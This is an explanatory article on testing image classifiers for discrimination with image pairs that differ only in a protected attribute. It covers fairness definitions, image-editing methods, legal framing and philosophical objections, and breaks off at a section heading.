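# Testing image classifiers for discrimination with image pairs that differ only in a protected attribute

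## What a paired-image test is and why it is used

A paired-image test checks an image classifier for discrimination by comparing its outputs for two images that differ only in one characteristic of the person shown. For example, the classifier might be a smile detector, which labels a photograph of a face "smiling" or "not smiling". The tester starts with a photograph of a smiling woman with light skin and makes a second version in which her skin is darker but her expression, hair, clothes and background stay the same. If the detector returns "smiling" for the first and "not smiling" for the second, the change in skin tone has changed the answer, which it should not do.

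A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Image classifiers are nearly always neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers come from training on examples. A classifier usually computes a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly an image counts as a smile, and compares it with a threshold to choose a label. With a threshold of 0.5, two images that score 0.56 and 0.47 get different labels. Two images that score 0.95 and 0.86 differ by the same amount but get the same label. The label the classifier chooses is the predicted label, and the correct label is the true label.

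A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as skin tone, sex or race, that should make no difference to the classifier's prediction. A pair is two images meant to differ only in that attribute. The altered image is called the counterfactual image because it shows how the original would look with a different value of the attribute. A flip is a change in the predicted label between the two images, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. For example, 30 flips in 1,000 pairs is a flip rate of 3%.

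### The résumé experiment

The design comes from the social sciences, where economists had long faced the same difficulty in studying employers. Surveys show that Black Americans fare worse in the labour market than white Americans with similar recorded skills. But employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and any of those things could explain the gap. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé either a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington.

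In the résumé experiment, each job ad typically received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one of each kind was randomly given an African-American name. Across the whole experiment, the same résumé was sent sometimes with a white name and sometimes with an African-American one. A single employer did not receive the same résumé under both names, as people often say, and would presumably have noticed the duplication. Of the 2,435 résumés with white names, 9.65% received callbacks, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names.

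Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 ads and the African-American applicants in 46. In the remaining 88% of ads they treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Some of the 157 unequal outcomes must reflect differences between the résumés, or chance. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between 111 and 46, which a total count of flips would hide.

A name is also only a stand-in for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name they were considering and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many did not connect with the expected race. They also checked whether employers were inferring social class from the names and found little evidence of it. Editing skin tone in a photograph raises similar questions about whether people perceive the intended race and whether the edit signals anything else.

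A classifier is much easier to test than an employer in one respect. An employer might become suspicious on seeing both members of a pair, but a tester can run a fixed program on both and compare the outputs directly, without random assignment. Matching the members is harder with photographs than with résumés, where the tester can change only the name. Before the résumé experiment, researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews after matching them on height, weight, dress and manner, and critics replied that the actors still differed in many ways. Edited photographs have a similar problem, because the two images can differ in ways the tester did not intend.

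### Why comparing groups does not isolate a cause

The more common way to look for bias in image classifiers is to collect photographs, sort them by group and compare error rates. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this with the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

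Those numbers show which groups the classifiers got wrong most often in these photographs, but not why. In this collection, 86.2% of the African parliamentarians had darker skin, against 3.1% of the Europeans, so comparing darker with lighter faces is close to comparing African portraits with Nordic ones, which also differ in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and members of both skin types. Error rates there were still between 23.8% and 36.0% for darker-skinned women, and zero for lighter-skinned women. This is decent evidence that picture quality is not the main explanation, although it rests on only about 27 lighter-skinned women. It does not rule out other explanations, and the researchers caution that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in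 the classifiers' training data.

For example, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that almost none of the light-skinned women in these portraits have short hair. A classifier that used long hair as a cue for "female" would then make more mistakes on darker-skinned women even if skin tone had no effect. To fix this, an engineer who blamed skin tone would add photographs of darker-skinned women to the training set, while one who blamed hair would add short-haired women of all skin tones. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that only an experiment that alters one attribute and holds the others fixed can tell these cases apart. Their experiment on synthetic faces reached a different conclusion from *Gender Shades*.

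### Changing one column of a table

Software engineers first used paired tests on tabular data. Each row describes a person and each column holds a characteristic, so the tester copies a row, changes the entry for sex and runs the model on both versions. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) shows such a pair from US census data. The two rows of fourteen numbers differ only in the ninth, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, but the model makes opposite predictions for them.

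*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, the first tool to automate this kind of test. Themis draws a row at random from all the rows that the data format allows, tries every other value of the protected attribute, and counts the row if any of them changes the output. If a share p of the r rows sampled so far has been counted, the margin of error is z√(p(1−p)/r), where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Sampling stops once the margin falls below a limit set by the tester. If the output changes for about 11% of rows, a margin of five percentage points requires about 265 rows, and a margin of one point about 6,600. The tester does not need to know the correct decision for any row, because any difference between the outputs counts as discrimination.

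Galhotra and colleagues also show that group statistics can miss discrimination. If a bank program lends to a random 30% of applicants of one race and to the 30% with the most savings of another, the approval rates are equal even though the program treats the two groups differently. A similar problem appeared in a decision tree trained on census data with a method meant to prevent discrimination by sex. Changing sex alone flipped the prediction for 11.27% of rows, but flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so the shares of men and women with a favourable prediction differed by only 0.52 percentage points.

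Changing only one column can miss unequal outcomes that arise through other columns. A lending program that ignores age and looks only at savings will pass a test on age, even if older applicants get more loans because they have more savings. Random rows may also describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

Random sampling is slow when discriminatory rows are rare. Aequitas, introduced in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018), adds a local search. It first samples at random, as Themis does, and keeps the discriminatory rows it finds. The local search starts from each of these rows and changes one unprotected column up or down by one unit. The reasoning is that a model tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a discriminatory row will often be discriminatory too. The most directed version of Aequitas also raises the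 probability of choosing columns and directions that have already produced discriminatory rows.

A flip rate depends on how the pairs were chosen, so anyone who reports one has to explain the method. On one classifier built to be fair, 3.45% of randomly generated rows were discriminatory, against 70.32% of those from the directed search. The higher figure measures how well the search found discriminatory rows, not how common they are. Udeshi and colleagues estimated from repeated random samples that 3.86% of all possible rows were discriminatory.

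Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) for neural networks in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. It uses gradients instead of trial and error. A tester with access to the network's internals can compute a gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the output changes as each input number changes. ADF takes a row that does not flip and finds the counterpart, with another value of the protected attribute, whose output differs most from that row's output. It computes the gradient at both rows, then shifts the unprotected columns where the two gradients have the same sign. Both rows receive the same shift, so they still differ only in the protected attribute.

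In a worked example, the starting row describes a man who works 40 hours a week. One round of changes raises his hours to 41 and alters his country and a few other entries. The classifier's output for this new row flips when the entry for sex changes. A local search then does the reverse of the first stage, altering the columns with the least influence on the output so that changing the entry for sex still flips it. Moving the hours back to 40 gives one more discriminatory row. On tabular data, Zhang and colleagues report finding about 24 times as many discriminatory rows as Aequitas did.

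The choice of starting rows also matters. Ma and colleagues trained a second model on data in which they had changed the protected entries. They then began the search from rows where the two models disagreed and a direct check confirmed a flip. With these starting rows, existing tools found 3,038 discriminatory rows on average, up from 1,803.

### Why images are harder

None of these tools works directly on photographs. A classifier receives a colour image 256 pixels square as 196,608 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. Sex or race appears only as a pattern across thousands of pixels, mixed up with the lighting, the camera and the haircut, so the tester has no single entry to change and somebody has to make the second image.

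*Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines unfairness using a transformation T, which turns an image of a person from group A into an image of the same person as a member of group B "while preserving other information". An image x is unfair for a classifier M if M(x) ≠ M(T(x)). In a table, T changes only the value of the protected attribute, so it is exact. For photographs, T is itself a trained network, and its mistakes affect the comparison. If it darkens the skin and also slightly flattens the smile, a smile detector's output may change because of the smile rather than the skin.

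### GANs, latent codes, encoders and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates which images in a mixed set are real photographs and which are generated. Over many rounds, training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart more accurately and the generator to make this harder, until the generated images look real. After training, a tester usually needs only the generator. Its output reflects the photographs it learned from. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, tended towards Caucasian-looking faces, as did its training set. Some GANs take a photograph as input instead of random numbers and return an altered version of it.

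The latent code is the list of numbers given to the generator. The same code always produces the same face if the generator's other settings stay fixed, and a small change in the code produces a slightly different face. Codes are useful for making pairs because many visible attributes correspond to a direction in which the code can be changed. If z is a code, G the generator and n the direction along which skin darkens, then G(z) and G(z + αn) should show much the same face with lighter and darker skin, and α sets the size of the change. In practice, a direction seldom changes only one attribute. If two attributes tended to occur together in the training photographs, changing one often changes the other.

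Unlike a generated face, a photograph of a real person does not come with a code, so the tester uses an encoder to get one. An encoder is a network that takes an image and returns a code from which the generator can approximately rebuild it. The tester then shifts the code and generates the altered image. The rebuilt face is rarely an exact copy, and an earring or a patch of background may go missing before any edit is made, so it can be safer to pair the edited image with the rebuilt one than with the original photograph.

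A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, developers add varying amounts of noise, or random speckle, to photographs, and the model learns to estimate what they added. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its estimate a little at a time over many steps, usually guided by a written description. To edit a photograph, a tester can add some noise to it and have the model remove the noise using a new description, such as the same portrait with darker skin. Adding more noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the original, so the person's jacket may change along with their skin. A mask limits such unwanted changes by marking the region that the model may redraw, but it can leave seams along the region's edge.

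## Choosing the fairness definition to test against

A tester has to choose a definition of fairness before making any pairs, because a classifier can satisfy one definition and fail another. Some definitions compare the classifier's outputs for two versions of one person, while others compare statistics for whole groups and don't involve pairs.

### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. In symbols,

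D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives person x each possible outcome. The distance d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and D measures how much their outcome probabilities differ. The condition requires D to be at most d(x, y). With two outcomes, D can be the difference in the probability of the favourable one. If a lender approves one applicant with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, D is 0.1, and the lender meets the condition only if the two applicants are at least 0.1 apart in creditworthiness.

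Finding d is the hard part. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to stay public and open to revision. A paired-image test needs just one assumption about d, that two images differing only in the protected attribute are at distance zero. A distance of zero requires the two outputs to be identical. The classifier M is therefore fair if no image x is unfair in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, meaning that M(x) ≠ M(T(x)).

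A classifier violates this definition if its prediction flips on even one pair, provided that T preserved everything else. Finding no flips in a million pairs doesn't prove that the classifier is fair, because its prediction might flip on the next one. The definition also ignores accuracy. A smile detector that labels every photograph "smiling" never flips, so a flip rate means little without an accuracy figure.

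### Counterfactual fairness

"Preserves everything else" is ambiguous when the protected attribute influences other characteristics. A structural causal model deals with this by specifying which variables influence which. It consists of unobserved background variables, observed variables, and an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its causes.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a car insurance example with three variables. A is the driver's race, U is how aggressively they drive, and X is how strongly they prefer red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can observe A and X but not U.

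As an example with invented numbers, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and let X = U + 2A, where U is the driver's aggressiveness. If a driver has A = 1 and X = 5, then U = 5 − 2 = 3. To find what X would have been if this driver had been of another race, we intervene by setting A to 0 while keeping U at 3, which gives X = 3. An insurer that charges $100 per unit of X would charge this driver $500, but only $300 in the counterfactual case, so the price is unfair.

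A premium of $100 × (X − 2A) is $300 either way, because X − 2A equals U. The fair formula therefore uses race, while the unfair one ignores it. A tester who changed only the race entry in a table, as Themis does, would misjudge both. The unfair formula would pass because X would stay at 5, and the fair one would fail because its premium would rise from $300 to $500.

The formal definition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

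for every output y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ is the prediction, and the subscript A←a′ means "set A to a′ and recompute whatever depends on it". In words, given what the insurer knows about this driver, each output would have been just as likely had the driver's race been different. A predictor is certain to satisfy this if it uses only variables that A does not influence, directly or indirectly.

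Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, applied the definition to image classifiers by editing the apparent gender or race of a face and comparing the outputs. The causal model determines what the edit should change. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, treat beards and hairlines as part of a person's visible sex, so an edit of sex should change them, but should leave hair length the same because they treat it as merely correlated with sex. Someone with a different causal model would make different pairs and might get a different flip rate. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, stress that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

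### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to anything an analyst thinks should not affect a prediction, such as a film's genre when a program estimates a reviewer's rating. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′, where X(a) is the input as it would have been with the irrelevant factor set to a. When the factor is a protected attribute, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

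A version for medical images, from Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, compares expected outputs:

E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z].

E is an average, Z stands for the patient's other features, and do(A = a) means setting the attribute to a rather than selecting patients who already have that value. The equation can hold even when individual predictions change. Suppose two patients have the same recorded features z, and changing the sex shown in their X-rays moves one patient's disease score from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other's from 0.6 to 0.4. The average stays at 0.5, so the equation holds, but both predictions flip at a threshold of 0.5. This cannot happen if z describes everything else in the image, because then the average covers only one image.

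### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Group definitions compare different people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the two most common ones. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give a label equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalised odds requires this separately among people with the same true label Y:

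P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

A smile detector satisfies equalised odds if it detects the same share of smiling faces in each group and wrongly reports a smile on the same share of unsmiling faces in each.

Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a collection are smiling. A perfect detector satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it labels a larger share of the women "smiling". Forcing it to satisfy parity would create mistakes. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates, which is 20 percentage points here. Demographic parity also permits obvious unfairness. For example, a bank program could satisfy it while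 choosing borrowers at random in one group and by their savings in the other.

Both group definitions need photographs from each group, with the group recorded, and equalised odds also needs the true labels. A pair test needs neither true labels nor a sample from each group, but it needs a way to make the second image. The group definitions depend only on the joint statistics of group, label and prediction. Hardt and colleagues prove that these statistics can be identical in situations that seem to differ in fairness, so no test based on them alone can tell those situations apart.

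### How pair tests and group tests can disagree

The two tables below show invented outputs from a smile detector. Everyone listed is smiling. Assume that the detector makes no mistakes on people who are not smiling, and that their pairs never flip.

**Illustrative table 1: every pair agrees, but error rates differ**

| Photograph | Skin tone in the original | Output for the original | Output for the altered image |
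|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighter | Smiling | Smiling |
| 2 | Lighter | Smiling | Smiling |
| 3 | Darker | Smiling | Smiling |
| 4 | Darker | Not smiling | Not smiling |

The flip rate is zero, but the detector misses half of the smiles in the darker-skinned group and none in the lighter-skinned group, so it fails equalised odds. This could happen if photograph 4 is dimly lit and dim lighting is more common in the photographs of darker-skinned people. Lightening the skin would not change the lighting, so the detector would still miss the smile.

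**Illustrative table 2: error rates are equal, but pairs disagree**

| Photograph | Skin tone in the original | Output for the original | Output for the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighter | Smiling | Not smiling |
| 2 | Lighter | Smiling | Smiling |
| 3 | Darker | Smiling | Not smiling |
| 4 | Darker | Smiling | Smiling |

Here the detector is right about every original photograph, so equalised odds holds, but half of the pairs flip. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) describe how this can happen in text classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. If two groups always appear in different contexts, a model can be right in all of those contexts and wrong whenever a swap puts one group in the other's context. The same could happen with faces if the training photographs showed lighter-skinned people mostly in studios and darker-skinned people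 mostly outdoors.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two kinds of definition nearly coincide, because any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity and any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that several causal models can fit the same data, so for any predictor with demographic parity, an opponent can pick a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Silva's point seems more important for a tester, because if equal shares of both groups are smiling, the detector in table 2 satisfies demographic parity and comparing the groups would never reveal the flips.

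Agreement within pairs can limit inequality between groups. For tables of data, Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap in favourable outcomes cannot exceed the share of rows that flip, as long as the test covers every possible row. In that full set, every combination of the other columns occurs equally often in both groups. The proof does not apply to real photographs, because lighting, hair and clothing all vary with the group.

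Veitch and colleagues show that the answer depends on what causes what. When the label causes the input, as a smile causes a pattern of pixels, their causal model implies that a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies equalised odds. But their causal model leaves out features that correlate with the protected attribute without being effects of it, such as the dim lighting in table 1. Jung and colleagues argue that photographs usually contain such features. They prove an upper limit on the gap between groups for a counterfactually fair classifier. The limit is the most that varying such a feature can change the output, averaged over the parts of the image that show the true label. A classifier that ignores the lighting would therefore have no gap from lighting. In their experiments, one training method reduced flips but widened the gap between groups.

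### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law contains a similar division. Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025) explain that disparate-impact liability covers conduct with a discriminatory effect, in contrast to intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. A pair test is closer to disparate treatment because a flip shows that the classifier treated two versions of one person differently, though it doesn't show intent. Group tests are closer to disparate impact. One such test, the "80% rule" described by Hardt and colleagues, flags a selection rate for one group that is at most 80% of the other group's. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) warn that neither US disparate-impact law nor the UK's rules on indirect discrimination require proof that the protected attribute caused the outcome. A classifier could therefore pass a test of counterfactual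 fairness and still break the law.

US federal agencies have recently been abandoning disparate impact. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its rules for programmes that receive federal money, and the Education Department made a similar change for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The executive order behind the Justice Department's rule did not change the underlying statutes. The law firm Hinshaw's note on the order, *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*, advises employers that workers can still bring disparate impact claims.

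### What to fix before running the test

A tester can compare the labels or the scores that a classifier gives the two images in a pair. Garg and colleagues compare scores and allow a tolerance ε: a classifier passes if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every input x and its counterfactual x′. With ε = 0.05 and a decision threshold of 0.5, a pair that scores 0.95 and 0.86 fails even though both images get the same label, while a pair that scores 0.51 and 0.49 passes even though the labels differ. Comparing labels is better when people will see and act on only the label. Comparing scores is safer when the threshold might change after the test, because two images that got the same label can get different ones at a new threshold.

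Sometimes the classifier's owner makes this choice. The four commercial services that Joo and Kärkkäinen tested returned a confidence score for a label only when they judged the label to be present, so if only one image in a pair received the label, there was no second score to compare. When a classifier has more than two labels, the tester also has to decide how much each change of label matters. Changing a face's predicted age from "20–29" to "30–39" does less harm than changing it to "60–69". Galhotra and colleagues let the tester assign a distance between 0 and 1 to any two outputs, which requires knowledge of the field.

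The tester must also decide how many flips to accept. The strict definition allows none, but few real classifiers would meet it. None of the five training methods that Jung and colleagues first compared on edited photographs of celebrities brought the flip rate to zero. Galhotra and colleagues instead report discrimination only when the rate reaches a limit θ. The mathematics does not determine θ, so the tester should base it on how much a flip would harm the person in the photograph. The tester should also write θ down before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to choose a limit that the classifier happens to meet.

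Finally, flips can go in two directions, and FlipTest, the method of Black and colleagues, shows why it helps to count them separately. It matches each woman in a dataset with a man, rather than editing anyone, and keeps the total distance between matched people as small as possible. It then counts the women who were hired although their counterparts were rejected, and the women who were rejected although their counterparts were hired. With equal numbers of women and men and an exact matching, each man is matched once, so the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of women, equals the gap in hiring rates. If the counts are equal, they cancel out and the gap is zero, much as opposite flips cancelled out in the census decision tree.

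In Black and colleagues' invented hiring data, the women who gained had much longer hair than those who lost, which suggests the model penalised women with short hair. Counting only the net effect would miss this. Counting only harmful flips makes sense when one label is plainly better for the person, as in hiring. For a smile detector, neither label is better, so it makes sense to count flips in both directions.

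### When the output should change

Some flips are correct, as when a gender classifier changes its answer because an edit made a woman's face look like a man's. The tester should leave such pairs out or expect them to flip. Garg and colleagues give a less obvious example, a program that detects toxic comments. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so forcing equal scores could hurt the people the test is meant to protect. They reasoned that such cases are rarer among comments that human raters had judged harmless, so they analysed those comments separately and gave them the most weight.

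Medical images often raise this problem. Breast cancer is much more common in women, and organs differ in size and shape with age and sex, so Petersen and colleagues argue that predictions should often differ between groups too. A classifier should also be less confident for a group whose tissue makes the disease harder to see. They also question what a "male counterfactual" of a woman's chest X-ray would be. Sex affects the shape of the torso, the distribution of tissue, the size of the organs and the way a disease appears. Changing all of these gives a typically male image, but it may also change the medical evidence, so a different diagnosis might be right.

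One answer is path-specific fairness, which blocks some routes from the attribute to the prediction and permits others. For example, a tester might allow a diagnosis to depend on sex through heart size but not through the outline of the breasts. Choosing which routes to permit is a medical and ethical judgement. Estimating the effect along each route usually requires data on every variable in the causal model, which hospitals often don't have. Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had applied path-specific fairness to medical images.

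## Deciding which visible features stand for the protected attribute

An image editor can change only visible features, such as skin colour, jawline or the presence of a beard, and not the person's sex or race. Before making any pairs, the tester therefore has to list the features that will stand for the protected attribute and those that must stay the same.

### Skin tone

Skin tone is the easiest case because it is a single visible quality with established scales. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types. Balestri (2026) explains in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* that it originally described how skin reacts to the sun, in mostly white populations, and that computer vision researchers borrowed it later. The scale represents darker skin poorly, and people with darker skin in particular find it less inclusive than other scales. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and is meant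 to cover the world's range of skin tones and keep tone separate from racial categories.

With both scales, a person usually matches a face to a step. A tester can instead compute the individual typology angle (ITA) from the pixels. The ITA uses L\* and b\*, two of the three numbers that describe a colour in the CIELAB system. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b\* is negative for bluish colours and positive for yellowish ones.

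ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) × 180/π

The factor 180/π converts the result to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. Skin with L\* = 65 and b\* = 18 has an ITA of arctan(15/18) × 180/π, or about 39.8°. With b\* unchanged, lowering L\* by 15 reduces the ITA to 0°, while raising L\* by 15 increases it to about 59.0°. Equal changes in L\* therefore produce unequal changes in ITA, so a tester who wants a lighter and a darker version equally far from the original has to decide whether to measure that distance in L\* or ITA.

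Dimmer lighting also lowers L\*, so the ITA measures the colour in the picture, not the pigment in the skin. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted the apparent tone by more than one step of the Monk scale. This is a bigger problem when the tester sorts the original photographs into "lighter" and "darker" than it is within a pair, where both images share the same lighting if the edit went well.

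The number of groups also affects the measured accuracy gap between them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that label skin lesions benign or malignant. Dividing the images into six skin-tone groups instead of three raised the average gap from 10.4 to 16.6 percentage points. Some of the increase may be noise from small groups, but wide groups also average out differences within them.

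In a paired test, the equivalent choice is how far to change the skin tone. A flip rate for pairs one Fitzpatrick step apart can't be compared with one for pairs that go from the lightest type to the darkest, so the tester should report the skin tones at both ends of the edit. Balakrishnan and colleagues left out faces whose skin tone fell in the middle fifth of their scale, so their results compare clearly light skin with clearly dark skin.

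### Sex

Sex shows in many features at once. For CelebA-CF, their set of edited celebrity photographs, Jung and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to help draw up a list of 20 masculine and feminine visual features. With advice from specialists in fairness, they kept nine:

- facial hair
- Adam's apple
- skin texture
- jawline
- chin shape
- brow ridge
- prominence of the cheekbones
- fullness of the lips
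- hairline

They then added makeup as a tenth item, although they say it is not a sex characteristic. Most of the feminine-looking faces in the original photographs wear makeup, and the editing model tended to remove it when it changed feminine features. Without this item, the people checking the pairs would have had to reject many of them just because the makeup was gone.

That was a reasonable way to keep enough pairs, but it makes flips harder to interpret. If a smile detector's output flips on a pair in which the lipstick has disappeared, the lipstick may be the reason. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that makeup clearly affected the errors of two gender classifiers. Smile detectors may not react to makeup in the same way, but the finding is a good reason to compare flip rates for pairs with and without a makeup change.

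The checkers were also instructed to judge whether at least some of the ten features had changed correctly. One pair might differ mainly in the beard and another in the jaw and lips, and both would count as a change of sex. Jung and colleagues call the attribute "sex" because "gender" can refer to a social identity. They concede that even the bodily characteristics are too complex for a two-valued label to represent fully.

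### Race

Skin tone is an incomplete stand-in for race, though it is much easier to edit. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested programs that rate the quality of pictures by raising or lowering the skin's L\* by up to 15 units in photographs of 210 real faces. Xu warns that such a shift does not reproduce a change of race, which also involves hair texture and the shape of the face. Xu also reports that Abdel Magid and colleagues, who audited similar programs, rejected skin tone as a stand-in because it leaves out hair texture and because estimates of skin tone in generated images depended heavily on lighting and shading.

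A test that alters only skin tone can miss a classifier's reactions to hair texture or facial shape. If the classifier's output changes, that is evidence about skin tone rather than race, because skin tone varies widely within every racial group. To draw conclusions about race, a tester needs to alter more features, and some scholars argue that no set of features would be enough.

### The objection that race and sex are not detachable features

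Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that tests of this kind rest on a mistake about what race is. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white makeup to see how people in New York would treat him as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can get around the practical difficulty of changing somebody's race, but rejects the idea that the change leaves an otherwise identical person.

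On the social constructivist view, racial categories grew out of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law rather than biology, and present-day institutions maintain them. Skin colour is a sign people use to place somebody in a category, but the category itself consists of those social relations. Kohler-Hausmann objects that a test which changes only the sign treats it as if it were race.

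Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the point by distinguishing causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms are constituents of a water molecule rather than causes of it, so if one hydrogen atom is removed, what remains is no longer water.

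Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one can change a single cause without changing any other relation in the model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social categories such as Catholicism. Sunday Mass, the authority of the Pope and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic would have if the religion had none of them. In their view, the expectation that men will study mathematics is likewise part of what sex means as a social status, not a separate effect of it.

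They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and unkind, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. So much else depends on skin colour that a test treating it as only a physical trait leaves out why the result matters.

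In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart ask which theory of race would make sense of "the same person, but of another race". Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is no race to change. Constructivists define race by ancestry, appearance and position in a hierarchy of power, so an edit cannot swap it. The only theory left is that race is a set of inherited physical traits, such as skin colour, hair texture and eye shape, and Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it as scientifically outdated.

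The objection is less a problem for the measurement than for calling the difference between the images "race". A classifier receives only pixels, and whether its output differs between two images does not depend on any theory of race. But the earlobe example suggests that a tester who calls the difference "race" must explain why treating these visible features unequally would wrong a group of people. That is easy to explain for skin tone and harder for the prominence of cheekbones.

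### Editing only observable traits

One way to avoid the objection is to stop claiming to edit a social category. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile detector on generated faces. They edited traits such as beards and heavy makeup, which are labelled in CelebA, the celebrity image dataset from which CelebA-CF also comes. They refused to use the label "Male" because it treats gender as binary and visible, and because celebrities present gender in only a narrow range of ways. An edit based on the label would combine stereotypes, and publishing the pictures might suggest that men and women ought to look like that. Denton and colleagues advise others to edit only observable facial characteristics.

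They answer the social-category objection by saying that a beard may go together with a gender identity but neither constitutes it nor follows from it. This works for the edit itself, since "the same face with a beard" is clear, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the detector reacts to beards. Showing sex discrimination requires a further argument about who has beards and how others treat those people, which relies on the social category again.

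Denton and colleagues needed the category even to make the edits. When they worked out how to add or remove each trait, they balanced the "Male" label between faces with and without the trait, so that adding a beard would not make the rest of the face more masculine. The traits are also less plainly observable than the advice suggests. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of CelebA's labels reduce a matter of degree to yes or no, with exceptions such as hats and neckties, and that many depend on the annotator's opinion.

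Editing one trait at a time can also miss a combined effect. Suppose a smile detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a smiling man's photograph a score of 0.58, and that removing his beard, softening his jaw and filling out his lips each lower the score by 0.03. Any one edit leaves the score above the threshold, at 0.55, but all three together lower it to 0.49 and flip the label.

### Defining the attribute as what onlookers perceive

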